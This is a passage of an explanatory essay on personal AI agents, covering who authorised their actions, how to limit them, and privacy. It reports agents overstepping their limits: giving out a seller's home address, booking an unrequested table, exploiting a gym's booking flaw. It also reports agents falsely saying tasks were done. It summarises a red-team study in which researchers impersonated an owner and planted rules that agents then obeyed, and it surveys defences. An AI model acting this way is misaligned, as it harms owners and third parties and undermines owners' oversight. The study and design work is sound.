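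In the dinner example, Ana told her agent to find out about her guests' allergies. She presumably meant for it to ask the guests, but the access token for her mailbox let it write anything to anyone. If the agent had emailed Dev's ex-wife to ask about shellfish, it would have followed Ana's words and permissions but not her wishes, and the ex-wife would have assumed that Ana was asking. Lawyers call the authority that others may reasonably assume an agent has "apparent authority", and it can sometimes bind a person who never granted it.

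Owners leave such gaps because writing full instructions can take longer than doing the task. The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) gives the example of asking an assistant to find the best deal on a new phone and buy it. The owner hasn't set a maximum price or said whether a seller with no returns policy is acceptable. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad recommendation, but an agent may have spent the money before its owner notices the mistake.

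### Cases without an attacker

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips reports that within a day, Muse had accepted an offer and given the buyer Robb's home address without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, also without his knowledge.

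Robb traced the disclosure to an "always allow" permission he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He thought Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. But the one setting let Muse answer questions, commit to a sale and tell a stranger where Robb lives, which are quite different powers. The buyer saw only messages from Robb's own account and had no reason to doubt them.

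Muse also suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. This was a mistake under any reading of the permissions, because Robb had stated the limit. Meta acknowledged the error. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he said he might turn it back on as the product improves.

Two users of Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, had milder surprises. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) relays both accounts from other outlets' reports. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that Instinct sent an innocuous email for her without consulting her. Another investor, Jason Yeh, asked it to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) mentions that completing a user's tasks "may include engaging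 third parties on your behalf". A user could accept that term and still expect Instinct not to book a table when asked only to find open reservations.

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, gave his agent a looser instruction. He wanted to see what OpenClaw could do and told the agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), the agent made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site for agents, and began screening possible partners. The agent arguably did what Luo said, since a dating site is a platform. Luo was looking for a partner, but he had not expected the profile and felt it did not show who he was. Anyone reading it could have assumed that he had chosen to join the site.

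Another popular MoltMatch profile used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no agent and did not use dating apps. Andy Chun, a professor in Hong Kong, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake social media account. If so, the agent may have had its owner's full authority, but Chong had not consented, and the owner could not consent for her through any setting.

The same problem arose at an Australian gym, where a man asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book him into a popular morning class (Sharma, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot*). The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist. The man had not asked for this, and he could not have authorised it, because nobody can delegate a power they don't have. The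 software's failure to stop the agent did not mean that the gym had given permission.

Vogel reports that major financial institutions found personal agents operating inside customers' online accounts, and that one agent called a bank without authorisation to file a complaint. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents. David Sacks, a White House adviser, answered that the customers had shared their data willingly. Dimon and Sacks were talking about different permissions, since customers can decide who acts for them, but the bank also has a say in who uses its systems.

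None of these stories shows how often agents exceed their authority. The security firm Manifold has counted 59 incidents since July 2025, according to Vogel. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of them. The true number of incidents is probably higher, but to calculate a rate we would also need to know how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

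### Six agents and twenty researchers

To provoke such failures, Shapira and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to try to break the six OpenClaw agents in their two-week trial. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner and access to the chat service Discord. The agents also managed email accounts and could run any command on their machines. The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents resisted.

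Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Doug and Mira listed files, moved data and ran commands for a researcher with no authority over them, even when the request did not benefit their owner. Another researcher told Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine emails.

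The researchers planted a fictional owner's social security number, bank account and medical details in ordinary emails that Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number, but when a researcher asked for the emails themselves, it handed them over with nothing removed.

**Impersonating the owner.** A researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash compared the account's permanent ID with the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name as proof of identity. Ash deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. In a later test, a researcher posing as Chris got Ash to email its contacts a made-up warning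 about a dangerous man.

**Disproportionate response.** A researcher told Ash a secret (a fictional password) and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup and did so once she confirmed. Chris had to reinstall the software. Ash was right to ask for approval before a destructive act, but it should have asked Chris.

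In another case, Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. He rejected each remedy as too small until Ash had removed names from its memory, shown him the changes and agreed to leave the server. Ash refused to show him the whole memory file, and it offered to erase the file but then refused. Its owner, Chris, could have ended the exchange at any point, but Ash had been making concessions to the researcher for more than an hour before Chris told it to stay, which it did immediately.

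**Agents can report that a task is complete when it is not.** After the reset, Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email on the provider's website. Ash also said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then answered the next person who wrote. When asked to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. An owner relying on these reports would have had no reason to step in. Agents in SovereignPA-Bench also told users that they had cancelled subscriptions that were still running.

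Some failures use up the owner's resources without anyone taking control of the agent. Two agents, Ash and Flux, were told to reply to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each put a mail server out of action, and the agents did not warn the owner that storage was filling up.

**Practices passed between agents.** Doug taught another agent, Mira, how to download research papers, and the two worked out why the method failed on Mira's machine. Harmful practices can spread the same way. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server, and Ash linked to the document from its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher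 added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server. Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. Anyone who could edit the document could now give Ash instructions, and might soon have been able to instruct Jarvis too.

The company running the model can also limit the owner's authority over the agent. Quinn's replies repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" when its owner asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues attribute the interruptions to Moonshot's service. Kimi's weights are open, but an owner who uses the model through the company's servers is still subject to the company's restrictions.

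### What the agents resisted

A researcher used encoded text, an image, fake configuration commands and fake tags indicating administrator rights to try to get an agent to spread hostile instructions. The agent refused every time, even when the researcher tried more than fourteen variations of the tags. An agent also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher explained that it was a harmless exercise.

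Jarvis, which had given away the bank account number, refused to alter it. A researcher pointed out that the mail server's files were on the same storage and that Jarvis could edit them directly, but Jarvis kept to the email interface it had been given. Unlike the agent at the Australian gym, it distinguished between what it could do and what it was allowed to do.

Doug and Mira rejected an email from a stranger who claimed to be their real owner and to have lost control of his accounts. Their check was unreliable because they asked the Discord account that the email described as stolen, and a thief in control of that account would have given the same reassuring answer. They also rejected every other form of proof the stranger offered, so an owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to regain access. On another occasion, Doug noticed that a researcher was making the same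 requests to both of them and warned Mira, who agreed to be more careful. Agents can evidently share warnings by the same route that carried Ash's constitution to Jarvis.

Shapira and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a dependable record of whom the agent serves, whom else its actions affect and what it owes to each. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully. OpenClaw tells the model in text who the owner is, but the model cannot verify that a new message comes from that person.

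### What a study without rates can establish

The study was exploratory and was not designed to estimate how often agents fail. One successful impersonation proves that impersonation is possible, but not how often the method works. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one found the private channel, and the study did not record every failed attempt.

Even a low rate can matter if attackers can keep trying. Suppose a trick works once in a hundred attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

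1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An agent that answers email all night gives attackers many attempts. But for an owner whom nobody is targeting, the rate of ordinary mistakes matters more. The study provides little evidence about that rate, because its participants were experts trying to cause trouble and the agents had broader powers than a careful owner would give them. The results also can't be used to rank the two models, because the Kimi and Claude agents had different owners and faced different attacks. The study is much more useful for deciding where to put safeguards than for estimating how dangerous a typical personal agent is.

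### Narrow permissions and spending limits

The most direct safeguard is to give the agent less power. Vogel argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send from it. Under that rule, Instinct could have read Stanton's email but not sent messages in her name. Robb could have let Muse answer questions and accept offers above his minimum, but required it to withhold his address until he confirmed a pickup time.

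One keyboard needs three rules, so a list of permissions takes work to write. It also has gaps, because an owner can't exclude a dating site without first thinking of it. Luo could instead have listed the sites his agent was allowed to join, but he installed it to learn what it could do, and he would have learned less that way.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting owners state permissions in ordinary language, then translating them into precise rules that software can enforce and people can inspect later. The translation could also get the owner's meaning wrong, but a mistake in a written rule is easier for the owner to correct before the agent acts than a misunderstanding inside the model.

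A limit also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Ash could rewrite its own operating instructions, including any limits written there. South and colleagues make a similar point about money. If an owner gives an agent a card number and tells it to stay within a budget, the budget holds only if the model follows the instruction. It is safer for a booking service to store the card and refuse any payment above the limit.

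Spending limits need careful wording as well. A cap of $50 per purchase still permits 20 purchases totalling $1,000, so the owner also needs a cap on the total. Yeh's table may have cost nothing to book, and the $200 became due only when he cancelled. A limit on the booking price alone would not have covered that charge.

Owners also need to be able to take permissions back. Vogel, citing TechCrunch, reports that one Instinct tester received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected the account. Vogel wants independent testers to check that agents disconnect fully and to repeat the tests as the models change.

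### Proof that the owner agreed

Narrow permissions protect the owner, but a website or a buyer can't tell from them what the agent may do. Robb's buyer had no way to learn that Robb hadn't approved the sale. Many services already use a standard called OAuth 2.0 to let one program use another on a person's behalf, for example when someone is asked whether an app may see their calendar. The person approves a list of permissions, and the service issues an access token for those permissions.

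*AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth fits agents badly because it assumes that a person is there to give consent and that one program deals directly with one service. An always-on agent may need a new permission while its owner is asleep, and it may pass part of the job to another agent. Developers who use OAuth unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the owner's token, so the service can't tell the agent from its owner, or to give the agent a permanent key with very broad access.

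South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and a related identity standard, OpenID Connect. In their scheme, which they call authenticated delegation, a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has granted the permissions it needs. It works roughly as follows:

1. The owner issues a digital credential that identifies the agent and lists what it may do and in which settings.
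2. A cryptographic signature ties the credential to the owner. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the text.
3. The agent presents the credential to a service or to another agent.
4. The recipient checks the signature and refuses any request outside the listed permissions.
5. The parties can later inspect the credential to establish what the owner approved.

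The credential can also describe what the agent is unable to do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read text but not video. With that information in the credential, a medical portal could flag a specialist's video recording for a person to review, so that the agent's advice would not leave it out unnoticed. An owner could also hold separate credentials for work and private life, and a service could reject one used in place of the other.

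The scheme is meant to work whether the agent runs on the owner's machine or on a company's servers, so it would suit both OpenClaw and Muse. It still requires trusted institutions, because something such as an email account or a government identity has to connect the signature to a person. A self-hosted agent would then also depend on the issuer of that account or identity. Services would learn more about who is behind each agent, and could use the credential to exclude agents as easily as to admit them.

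Authority is still hard to trace through a chain of agents. If Ana's agent hires a shopping agent, and that agent hires a delivery agent, the shop needs to know that the order came from Ana. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes a standard way to represent and check such chains. But as of April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that would let every service along a chain trace the authority back to a person.

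A signature also proves only what the owner signed. If Robb had signed a credential as broad as "always allow", Muse could have presented valid proof that it was authorised to give out his address. The table shows how the remedies apply to five of the cases.

| Case | Narrower permissions | Spending limit | Approval by the owner | Signed credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse gives out Robb's address | Yes, if they exclude the address | No | Yes | Only if it excludes the address and the marketplace checks it |
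| Instinct books a table | Yes, if they allow only searching | Only if it counts cancellation fees | Yes | Only if it excludes bookings and the restaurant checks it |
| OpenClaw makes a dating profile | Yes, if they name the allowed sites | No | Yes | Only if the site asks for one |
| An impostor gets Ash to delete its files | Yes, if Ash cannot delete them | No | Yes, if the request goes to a verified account | Yes, if Ash's software requires the owner's signature |
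| Ash removes members under planted rules | Yes, if Ash cannot remove members | No | Yes | Only if the server checks for this permission |

### How often to ask

Requiring approval could have stopped all five if the owner had read and understood the request. For Yeh, "Book this table?" would not have been enough, but a request that also mentioned the $200 cancellation charge might have been. However, each approval takes up some of the attention that the agent was supposed to save its owner.

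A simple calculation shows when a request is worth making. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is a mistake, *d* the chance that the owner spots the mistake when asked, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the owner's time. Asking is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Suppose one action in 200 is a mistake, and reading a request takes the owner 15 seconds, worth about 8 cents at $20 an hour. An attentive owner who catches half of the mistakes should want to be asked about any action where a mistake could lose them more than about $33. That includes Yeh's reservation but not a badly worded reminder.

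Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many of them. If the owner in the example gets so used to pressing "yes" that they catch only one mistake in 20, the threshold rises to about $333, and even the request about the $200 fee is no longer worth the interruption. Needless requests therefore waste the owner's time and also make them less likely to catch mistakes in the important ones. These numbers are illustrative, and Robb's experience does not show how quickly attention fades, since he chose "always allow" at the start and not after weeks of interruptions.

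Designers can make better use of the owner's attention by having the agent ask only about actions that spend money, disclose something sensitive, change who has access or destroy data. They can also make some actions reversible. If an agent holds each email for ten minutes before sending it, the owner can stop a bad one if they happen to look, without having to approve every email. A delay would not have helped Robb much, however, if he had no notice that a message was waiting.

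Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, recommends in *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) that nobody develop fully autonomous agents. The paper ranks systems by how much control passes from people to software. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses among tools and decides when to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code, so the developer cannot list in advance what the system might do. Hugging Face argues that such an agent could override all human control, and that the danger comes from the same freedom that makes agents useful. It accepts that semi-autonomous agents may be worth their risks, depending on their tasks and how people control them.

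By that definition, an OpenClaw agent with free use of the command line is already fully autonomous. Shapira and colleagues use a different scale, on which their agents had a level 2 understanding but took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration.

The usual reply is that requiring constant approval removes the benefit. An agent that needs its owner's approval for each step cannot work overnight, and the people with the least time or energy to answer its questions often need the most help. Shapira and colleagues concede that restricting an agent's autonomy reduces its value, but they consider restrictions critical where no other safeguards exist.

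This reply is convincing against requiring approval for everything, but Hugging Face does not demand that. It is weaker against requiring approval for a few serious actions. It is harder to say whether writing code is the right place for the limit. That limit fits Ash, which set up programs that ran indefinitely on its owner's machine, but it fits Muse poorly, because Muse gave out Robb's address in an ordinary message. An agent that writes code on an isolated computer, without the owner's passwords, may do less damage than one that can only send messages but has someone's home address and permission to use it.

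A limit based on consequences would cover both, but someone has to set it. Meta can require approval before any Muse gives out an address, and can apply this to every user at once. OpenClaw's developers can choose safer defaults, but an owner can turn them off, and anyone with a copy of the code can remove them.

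## Privacy for users and for the people they deal with

An owner's approval reflects what the owner wants, but much of the information an agent handles is about other people. Ben's peanut allergy is now recorded in Ana's long-term notes, and Ana can approve every use of that information without Ben being told.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as contextual integrity, which means that personal information flows by the legitimate norms of its setting, such as medicine, work or friendship. A flow that breaks those norms violates privacy. A patient loses no privacy by describing a symptom to a doctor, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by telling the patient's employer about it. If privacy meant secrecy, Ben would have lost his when Ana learned of the allergy, even though he wanted her to know.

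Five parameters describe a flow of information: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes, such as consent, confidence, a legal duty or a sale). A change in any parameter can make an acceptable flow wrong. Nissenbaum points out that street cameras change the terms because people in the street can't see who is watching through them. She is answering defenders of the cameras, who argue that anyone could see those people anyway.

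Nissenbaum presumes in favour of existing norms, but they can be bad or out of date, so she then compares the new practice with the old by the interests of the people affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality does well on the last test, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. Critics say that norms often become established because they suit the powerful, and Nissenbaum accepts that this may be true. She is also inclined to add a sixth parameter, how the recipient uses the information. This matters for agents because a model provider could use information about Ben's allergy to plan a menu or to train its next model.

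### Where Ben's allergy goes

Suppose that a month after the dinner, Ana asks her agent to book a restaurant for the same friends, and later a lunch for colleagues including Ben. In every flow in the table, the subject is Ben and the type of information is a food allergy.

| Sender | Recipient | Terms | Does it fit the norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, through his agent | Ana | Between friends, to make dinner safe | Yes |
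| Ana's agent | Its model provider | The provider's contract with Ana | Unsettled, since the practice is new |
| Ana's agent | The restaurant | So that the kitchen can avoid peanuts | Yes, if Ben is coming |
| Ana's agent | Everyone in the office | In an email about the lunch | Doubtful, unless Ben agrees |

Ben does not know the restaurant, but telling it about his allergy serves the purpose for which he gave the information. The case for telling the model provider is weaker. The provider makes the booking possible, which benefits Ben, so sharing the information with it might pass Nissenbaum's test if the provider used it for nothing else.

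Ordinary permissions can't separate these cases. Ana has allowed her agent to read its notes and send email, and the message to the office needs the same two permissions as the message to the restaurant.

### One memory for every part of life

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025; accepted for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) measures how often language models put remembered facts into messages where they don't belong. The benchmark has ten fictional people, with an average of 147 facts each about health, money, work, relationships and other areas. The model receives all the facts about one person and has to write a message for one purpose, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms in an emergency room.

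GPT-5 decided which facts belonged in each message while playing three personas, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. The benchmark counts only the cases where all three personas agreed. Another model then checked which facts each message stated in full. Each task was attempted five times, and the violation score is the share of facts that appeared in a message where they did not belong in at least one attempt. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the messages included.

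| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-5's score was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25% only when the model attempted each task five times, so the 25% does not mean that a quarter of its messages leaked something. Some of the leaks were serious. Messages from GPT-5 and Qwen-3 disclosed a suspended nursing licence to a landlord, a divorce case number to an employer's benefits office, and a withheld bonus to an emergency room.

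A calculation shows why a single memory makes such mistakes likely. The average task in CIMemories has about seven facts that belong in the message and 84 that do not. Suppose that a model includes each of the 84 with a probability of one in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

one message: 1 − 0.999⁸⁴ ≈ 8%

45 messages: 1 − 0.999³⁷⁸⁰ ≈ 98%

If the model could access only ten irrelevant facts each time, the chance over 45 messages would fall to 36%. Similarly, when Mireshghallah and colleagues added more irrelevant facts to GPT-5's memory in their experiment, violations rose steadily and completeness stayed the same.

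One remedy is to divide the memory. In *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues investigate three ways to do this without altering the model: fixed compartments, compartments that change with the content, and a two-level tree. But some facts belong in more than one compartment, as Ben's allergy belongs under both health and friends. Dividing memory by subject also does not prevent mistakes within a subject. In CIMemories, GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial details it needed, but also 14% of those it should not have had.

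Telling GPT-5 to be careful mostly made it disclose less of everything, including what the recipient needed. Larger models helped up to a point, and a version of Qwen-3 that reasoned before answering leaked less while its answers stayed almost as complete. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that tuning a model for helpfulness can lead it to disclose private memories without being asked, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An owner who tunes an open-weight model at home could cause this without noticing.

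The models in CIMemories date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents on sale now. The test also involves no tools or conversation, and a model produced its answer key. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the data because many memories make sense only alongside others, and because a large share of the published labels are empty, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some empty labels are to be expected, since the design leaves out the roughly 56 facts per task on which the three kinds of people disagreed or GPT-5 abstained.

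### What assistants keep and what they show

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people with about 83 personal facts each, and had them mention the facts while getting help with everyday tasks. Neither person asked an assistant to remember anything.

The researchers then deleted the chats, which left only the saved memory. They looked at the memory page that users can see, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each fact separately. Finally, they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and asked again.

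| Assistant | Facts stored | Facts on the memory page | Specific questions that revealed the fact | The same, after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 35% | 27% |
| Copilot | 40% | None | 25% | 24% |
| Gemini | 34% | None | 10% | 0% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 10% | 0.6% |

Across all five assistants, specific questions uncovered 21 percentage points more of the facts than the memory page showed, and users can't ask a company to delete facts they don't know it has.

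Deletion worked almost completely for Gemini and Claude in this test, and hardly at all for Copilot. But Copilot's rate after deletion was only 2% in a second version of the test, where the facts were in pasted text with phrases such as "remember this". Such a large difference suggests that results from two fictional people are imprecise. The researchers used unusual facts to rule out lucky guesses. An assistant could still guess someone's relationship status, but it is much less likely to guess ulcerative colitis, which ChatGPT revealed after deletion.

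The pasted text also increased what most assistants stored. Copilot went from storing 40% of the facts to 65%, and Claude, which had saved no identifiers such as phone numbers, saved half of them. This matters more for an agent that reads an inbox all day, because other people's emails often contain requests to remember things.

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether an agent could leak memories through its actions. Gemini was the only assistant tested that would send emails by itself. It put 71% of the remembered facts into an email to an outsider at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage, although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. The leak rate was 32%, but the prompts were designed to draw the facts out, so ordinary use should produce fewer leaks. The study did not include Muse, dots or OpenClaw.

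### Revoking access

Disconnecting an account stops an agent from reading anything new but doesn't remove what it has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the whole transaction history in under a second, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

Early testers of Instinct had trouble even with the copies that a company can delete. According to Captain Compliance, a privacy software company, the product designer Peter Yang said that Instinct would not delete his Gmail records when he asked, and that its team later added a setting for deleting outside data. Instinct also kept summarising the inbox of another tester, Claire Vo, after she disconnected it. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists this continued access under *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses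 User Data* (2026). Much of the coverage goes back to one TechCrunch report about a few testers, so it shows that deletion failed for some people, but not how often it fails.

SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports that the terms of service gave Instinct a perpetual licence to train models on users' material, and that the software could record their screens and typing. Instinct says in its privacy policy that it doesn't sell users' information or give it to data brokers. A user who accepts that promise could still object to the licence, because deleting an email from storage does not remove its influence on a model trained on it. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator acknowledging that it may be impossible to erase such data without retraining or deleting the model.

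### Tracking each private item

An agent that never receives a fact doesn't have to forget it. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, built a system called GAAP that keeps private values away from the model and controls where they go. Ana's restaurant booking would work roughly like this:

1. Ana asks her agent to book a table and pass on Ben's allergy. She refers to the allergy by name and does not type "peanuts".
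2. The model writes a plan in a simple programming language: look up the item called "Ben's allergy" and email it to the restaurant.
3. GAAP runs the plan. When it looks up the value, it attaches a label that follows the value into anything the plan makes from it.
4. Before the email goes out, GAAP checks whether Ana has allowed this item to go to this recipient. If she has never decided, GAAP asks her and saves the answer.
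5. GAAP records the disclosure. If the restaurant sends a confirmation and the agent tries to forward it to Chloe, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing Ben's allergy and checks again.

GAAP guarantees that no private item reaches an outside party, including the model provider, unless the owner has allowed it, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The guarantee comes from fixed rules and does not depend on a model's judgement. Stanley and colleagues ran seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, and none got private data past GAAP. Two defences that rely on a second model, either to judge each action or to write the rules for it, each failed on at least some tasks against five of the seven attacks.

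GAAP doesn't protect anything the owner types into a request or hide the time of the request. It controls only disclosure, so a deceived agent could still cancel the booking or delete a file. It also depends on accurate descriptions of what each service does with the data it receives.

In Nissenbaum's terms, GAAP checks the type of information and the recipient but not the purpose. If Ana allows information about Ben's allergy to be shared with the restaurant for one dinner, the permission also covers later emails, unless she chooses to allow it just once. GAAP requires only Ana's permission, not Ben's.

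The protection makes the agent slower and more expensive to run. Tasks in two standard test suites took 188 seconds on average, compared with 28 for an unprotected agent, and running both suites cost $81 instead of $28. GAAP completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent in one suite and 10% fewer in the other. In a run of 100 tasks, saving the user's answers reduced the number of questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. An owner whose agent did 20 such tasks a day would still get 30 questions, which could cause approval fatigue, though the number should fall as the agent repeats familiar tasks.

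### People who never agreed

Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech pointed out to Grantham-Philips that an agent reading its owner's inbox also reads what friends and family have written, whether or not they agreed. Not using an agent yourself offers little protection. If 5% of people connected an agent to their messages, and you wrote to 50 people, there would be a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that at least one of them had connected one, assuming they decide independently.

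End-to-end encryption doesn't stop a user's agent from reading messages that other people send. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarise and send messages through Apple's Messages app on a Mac. Many of those messages are end-to-end encrypted, which means only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. A critic in Fortune (2026) compares the plugin to spyware because it reads messages after the recipient's Mac has decrypted them. OpenAI says ChatGPT opens Messages only when the user asks for something from it. According to Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, OpenAI also says that it processes and stores message content locally by default. Those limits protect the user who makes the request, but the lawyer or friend they are messaging has no setting to change.

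The Freedom of the Press Foundation observes that people have always had to trust whoever they write to, including on Signal, though AI amplifies the risk. Even without an agent, Ana could have forwarded Ben's message or told someone about it. That is a fair reply to the claim that agents created the problem, but it understates what has changed. A friend who gossips chooses what to repeat and to whom, whereas an agent can routinely send whole conversations to a company, and Ana may not think of this as telling anyone.

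Owners and companies also disagree about what owners have permitted. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, reported in September that Muse had watched the notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that the integration is "entirely opt-in", because a user has to turn on both Apple's Full Disk Access setting and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten says he did not grant those permissions. Apple has since announced new controls on agents' access, without naming Muse.

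Both accounts could be true if the software had a fault, because Stone described how Muse is supposed to get access and Aten described what it did on one computer. A record of the Mac's settings and Muse's activity at the time could settle the matter. Even if Meta is right that Aten opted in, the people who texted him did not opt in.

Agents could also help people protect their privacy. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, interviewed 12 people about privacy problems that cross several apps, then showed 116 people in the US nine ideas for agents to address them. The three favourites all dealt with information that people had already shared, for example by finding old posts and removing those they no longer wanted to share. Participants judged storyboards rather than working agents, so the study is evidence of demand, not of whether such agents work. A clean-up agent would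 also need access to most of its owner's accounts, including everything other people had sent there.

### Are local agents private?

Whether a local agent keeps its owner's data private, as supporters of self-hosting often say it does, depends on where the model runs and whom the agent communicates with.

| Arrangement | What leaves the owner's device | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Own machine, hosted model | The request, the profile, retrieved notes, and any email or page the agent is working on | The model provider |
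| Own machine, local model | Nothing for the model, but emails, searches and orders still go out | The services and people who receive them |
| Company's servers | Whatever the owner shares or connects | The company, unless only the owner has the key |
| Conversation with another agent | Whatever the agent writes | The other owner and, often, that agent's model provider |

GAAP could reduce the data a hosted model receives by withholding private values until the owner approves. Apple's Siri AI runs on the device but sends complex requests to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

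Muse's privacy rests mainly on Meta's promises. Gear Live (2026) reports that Meta keeps Muse conversations away from its advertising systems and lets users opt out of training. It also mentions that Meta paid a $5 billion penalty to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019 over privacy violations. Meta's policy bars the company from looking at a user's Muse data, but the current design does not technically prevent it. The promised version, with a key that only the owner holds, would protect that data much better.

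The claim is largely true of the owner's notes, since a local open-weight model does keep them from a model provider. It is much weaker when the agent deals with other people. Before special training, the small open-weight models that Huang and colleagues tested leaked far more secrets than Claude Opus 4.8, and an owner who downloads a standard model doesn't get that training. Even if Ana's agent runs entirely at home, information about Ben's allergy ends up on Meta's servers if the agent sends it to Chloe's Muse.

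### Who is responsible under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf. People have a right to see the data a controller holds about them and, in many cases, to have it deleted.

Ana decides why her agent records Ben's allergy, so she appears to be a controller under the GDPR. But the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, which almost certainly includes planning dinner for friends. According to its preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household activities, so Meta and OpenAI can't rely on the exemption for Muse and dots. A company is probably a processor if it only follows the owner's instructions, but if it also trains its models on the data,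 it is a controller for that purpose.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show the limits of the exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had published details about her colleagues on a website, because anyone could read them. In *Ryneš* (2014), it did not cover a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. Ana would therefore probably lose the exemption if her agent posted her guests' allergies on Moltbook, or if she ran a catering business and used the agent for its clients.

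An agent that reads all of its owner's messages at home is a harder case. Like the camera in *Ryneš*, it continuously records people who have not agreed to be recorded. But unlike the people that camera filmed in the street, these people chose to write to the owner, who could always read and keep what they sent.

Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply existing rights of access and deletion to assistants' long-term memory. Companies would have to disclose everything about a user that could affect an agent's later behaviour, and keep deleted information out of its answers and actions. This would help Ana more than Ben. If Ana used Muse and Ben asked Meta what it held about him, Meta would have to search Ana's private files to find out, which it could not do once only Ana had the key.

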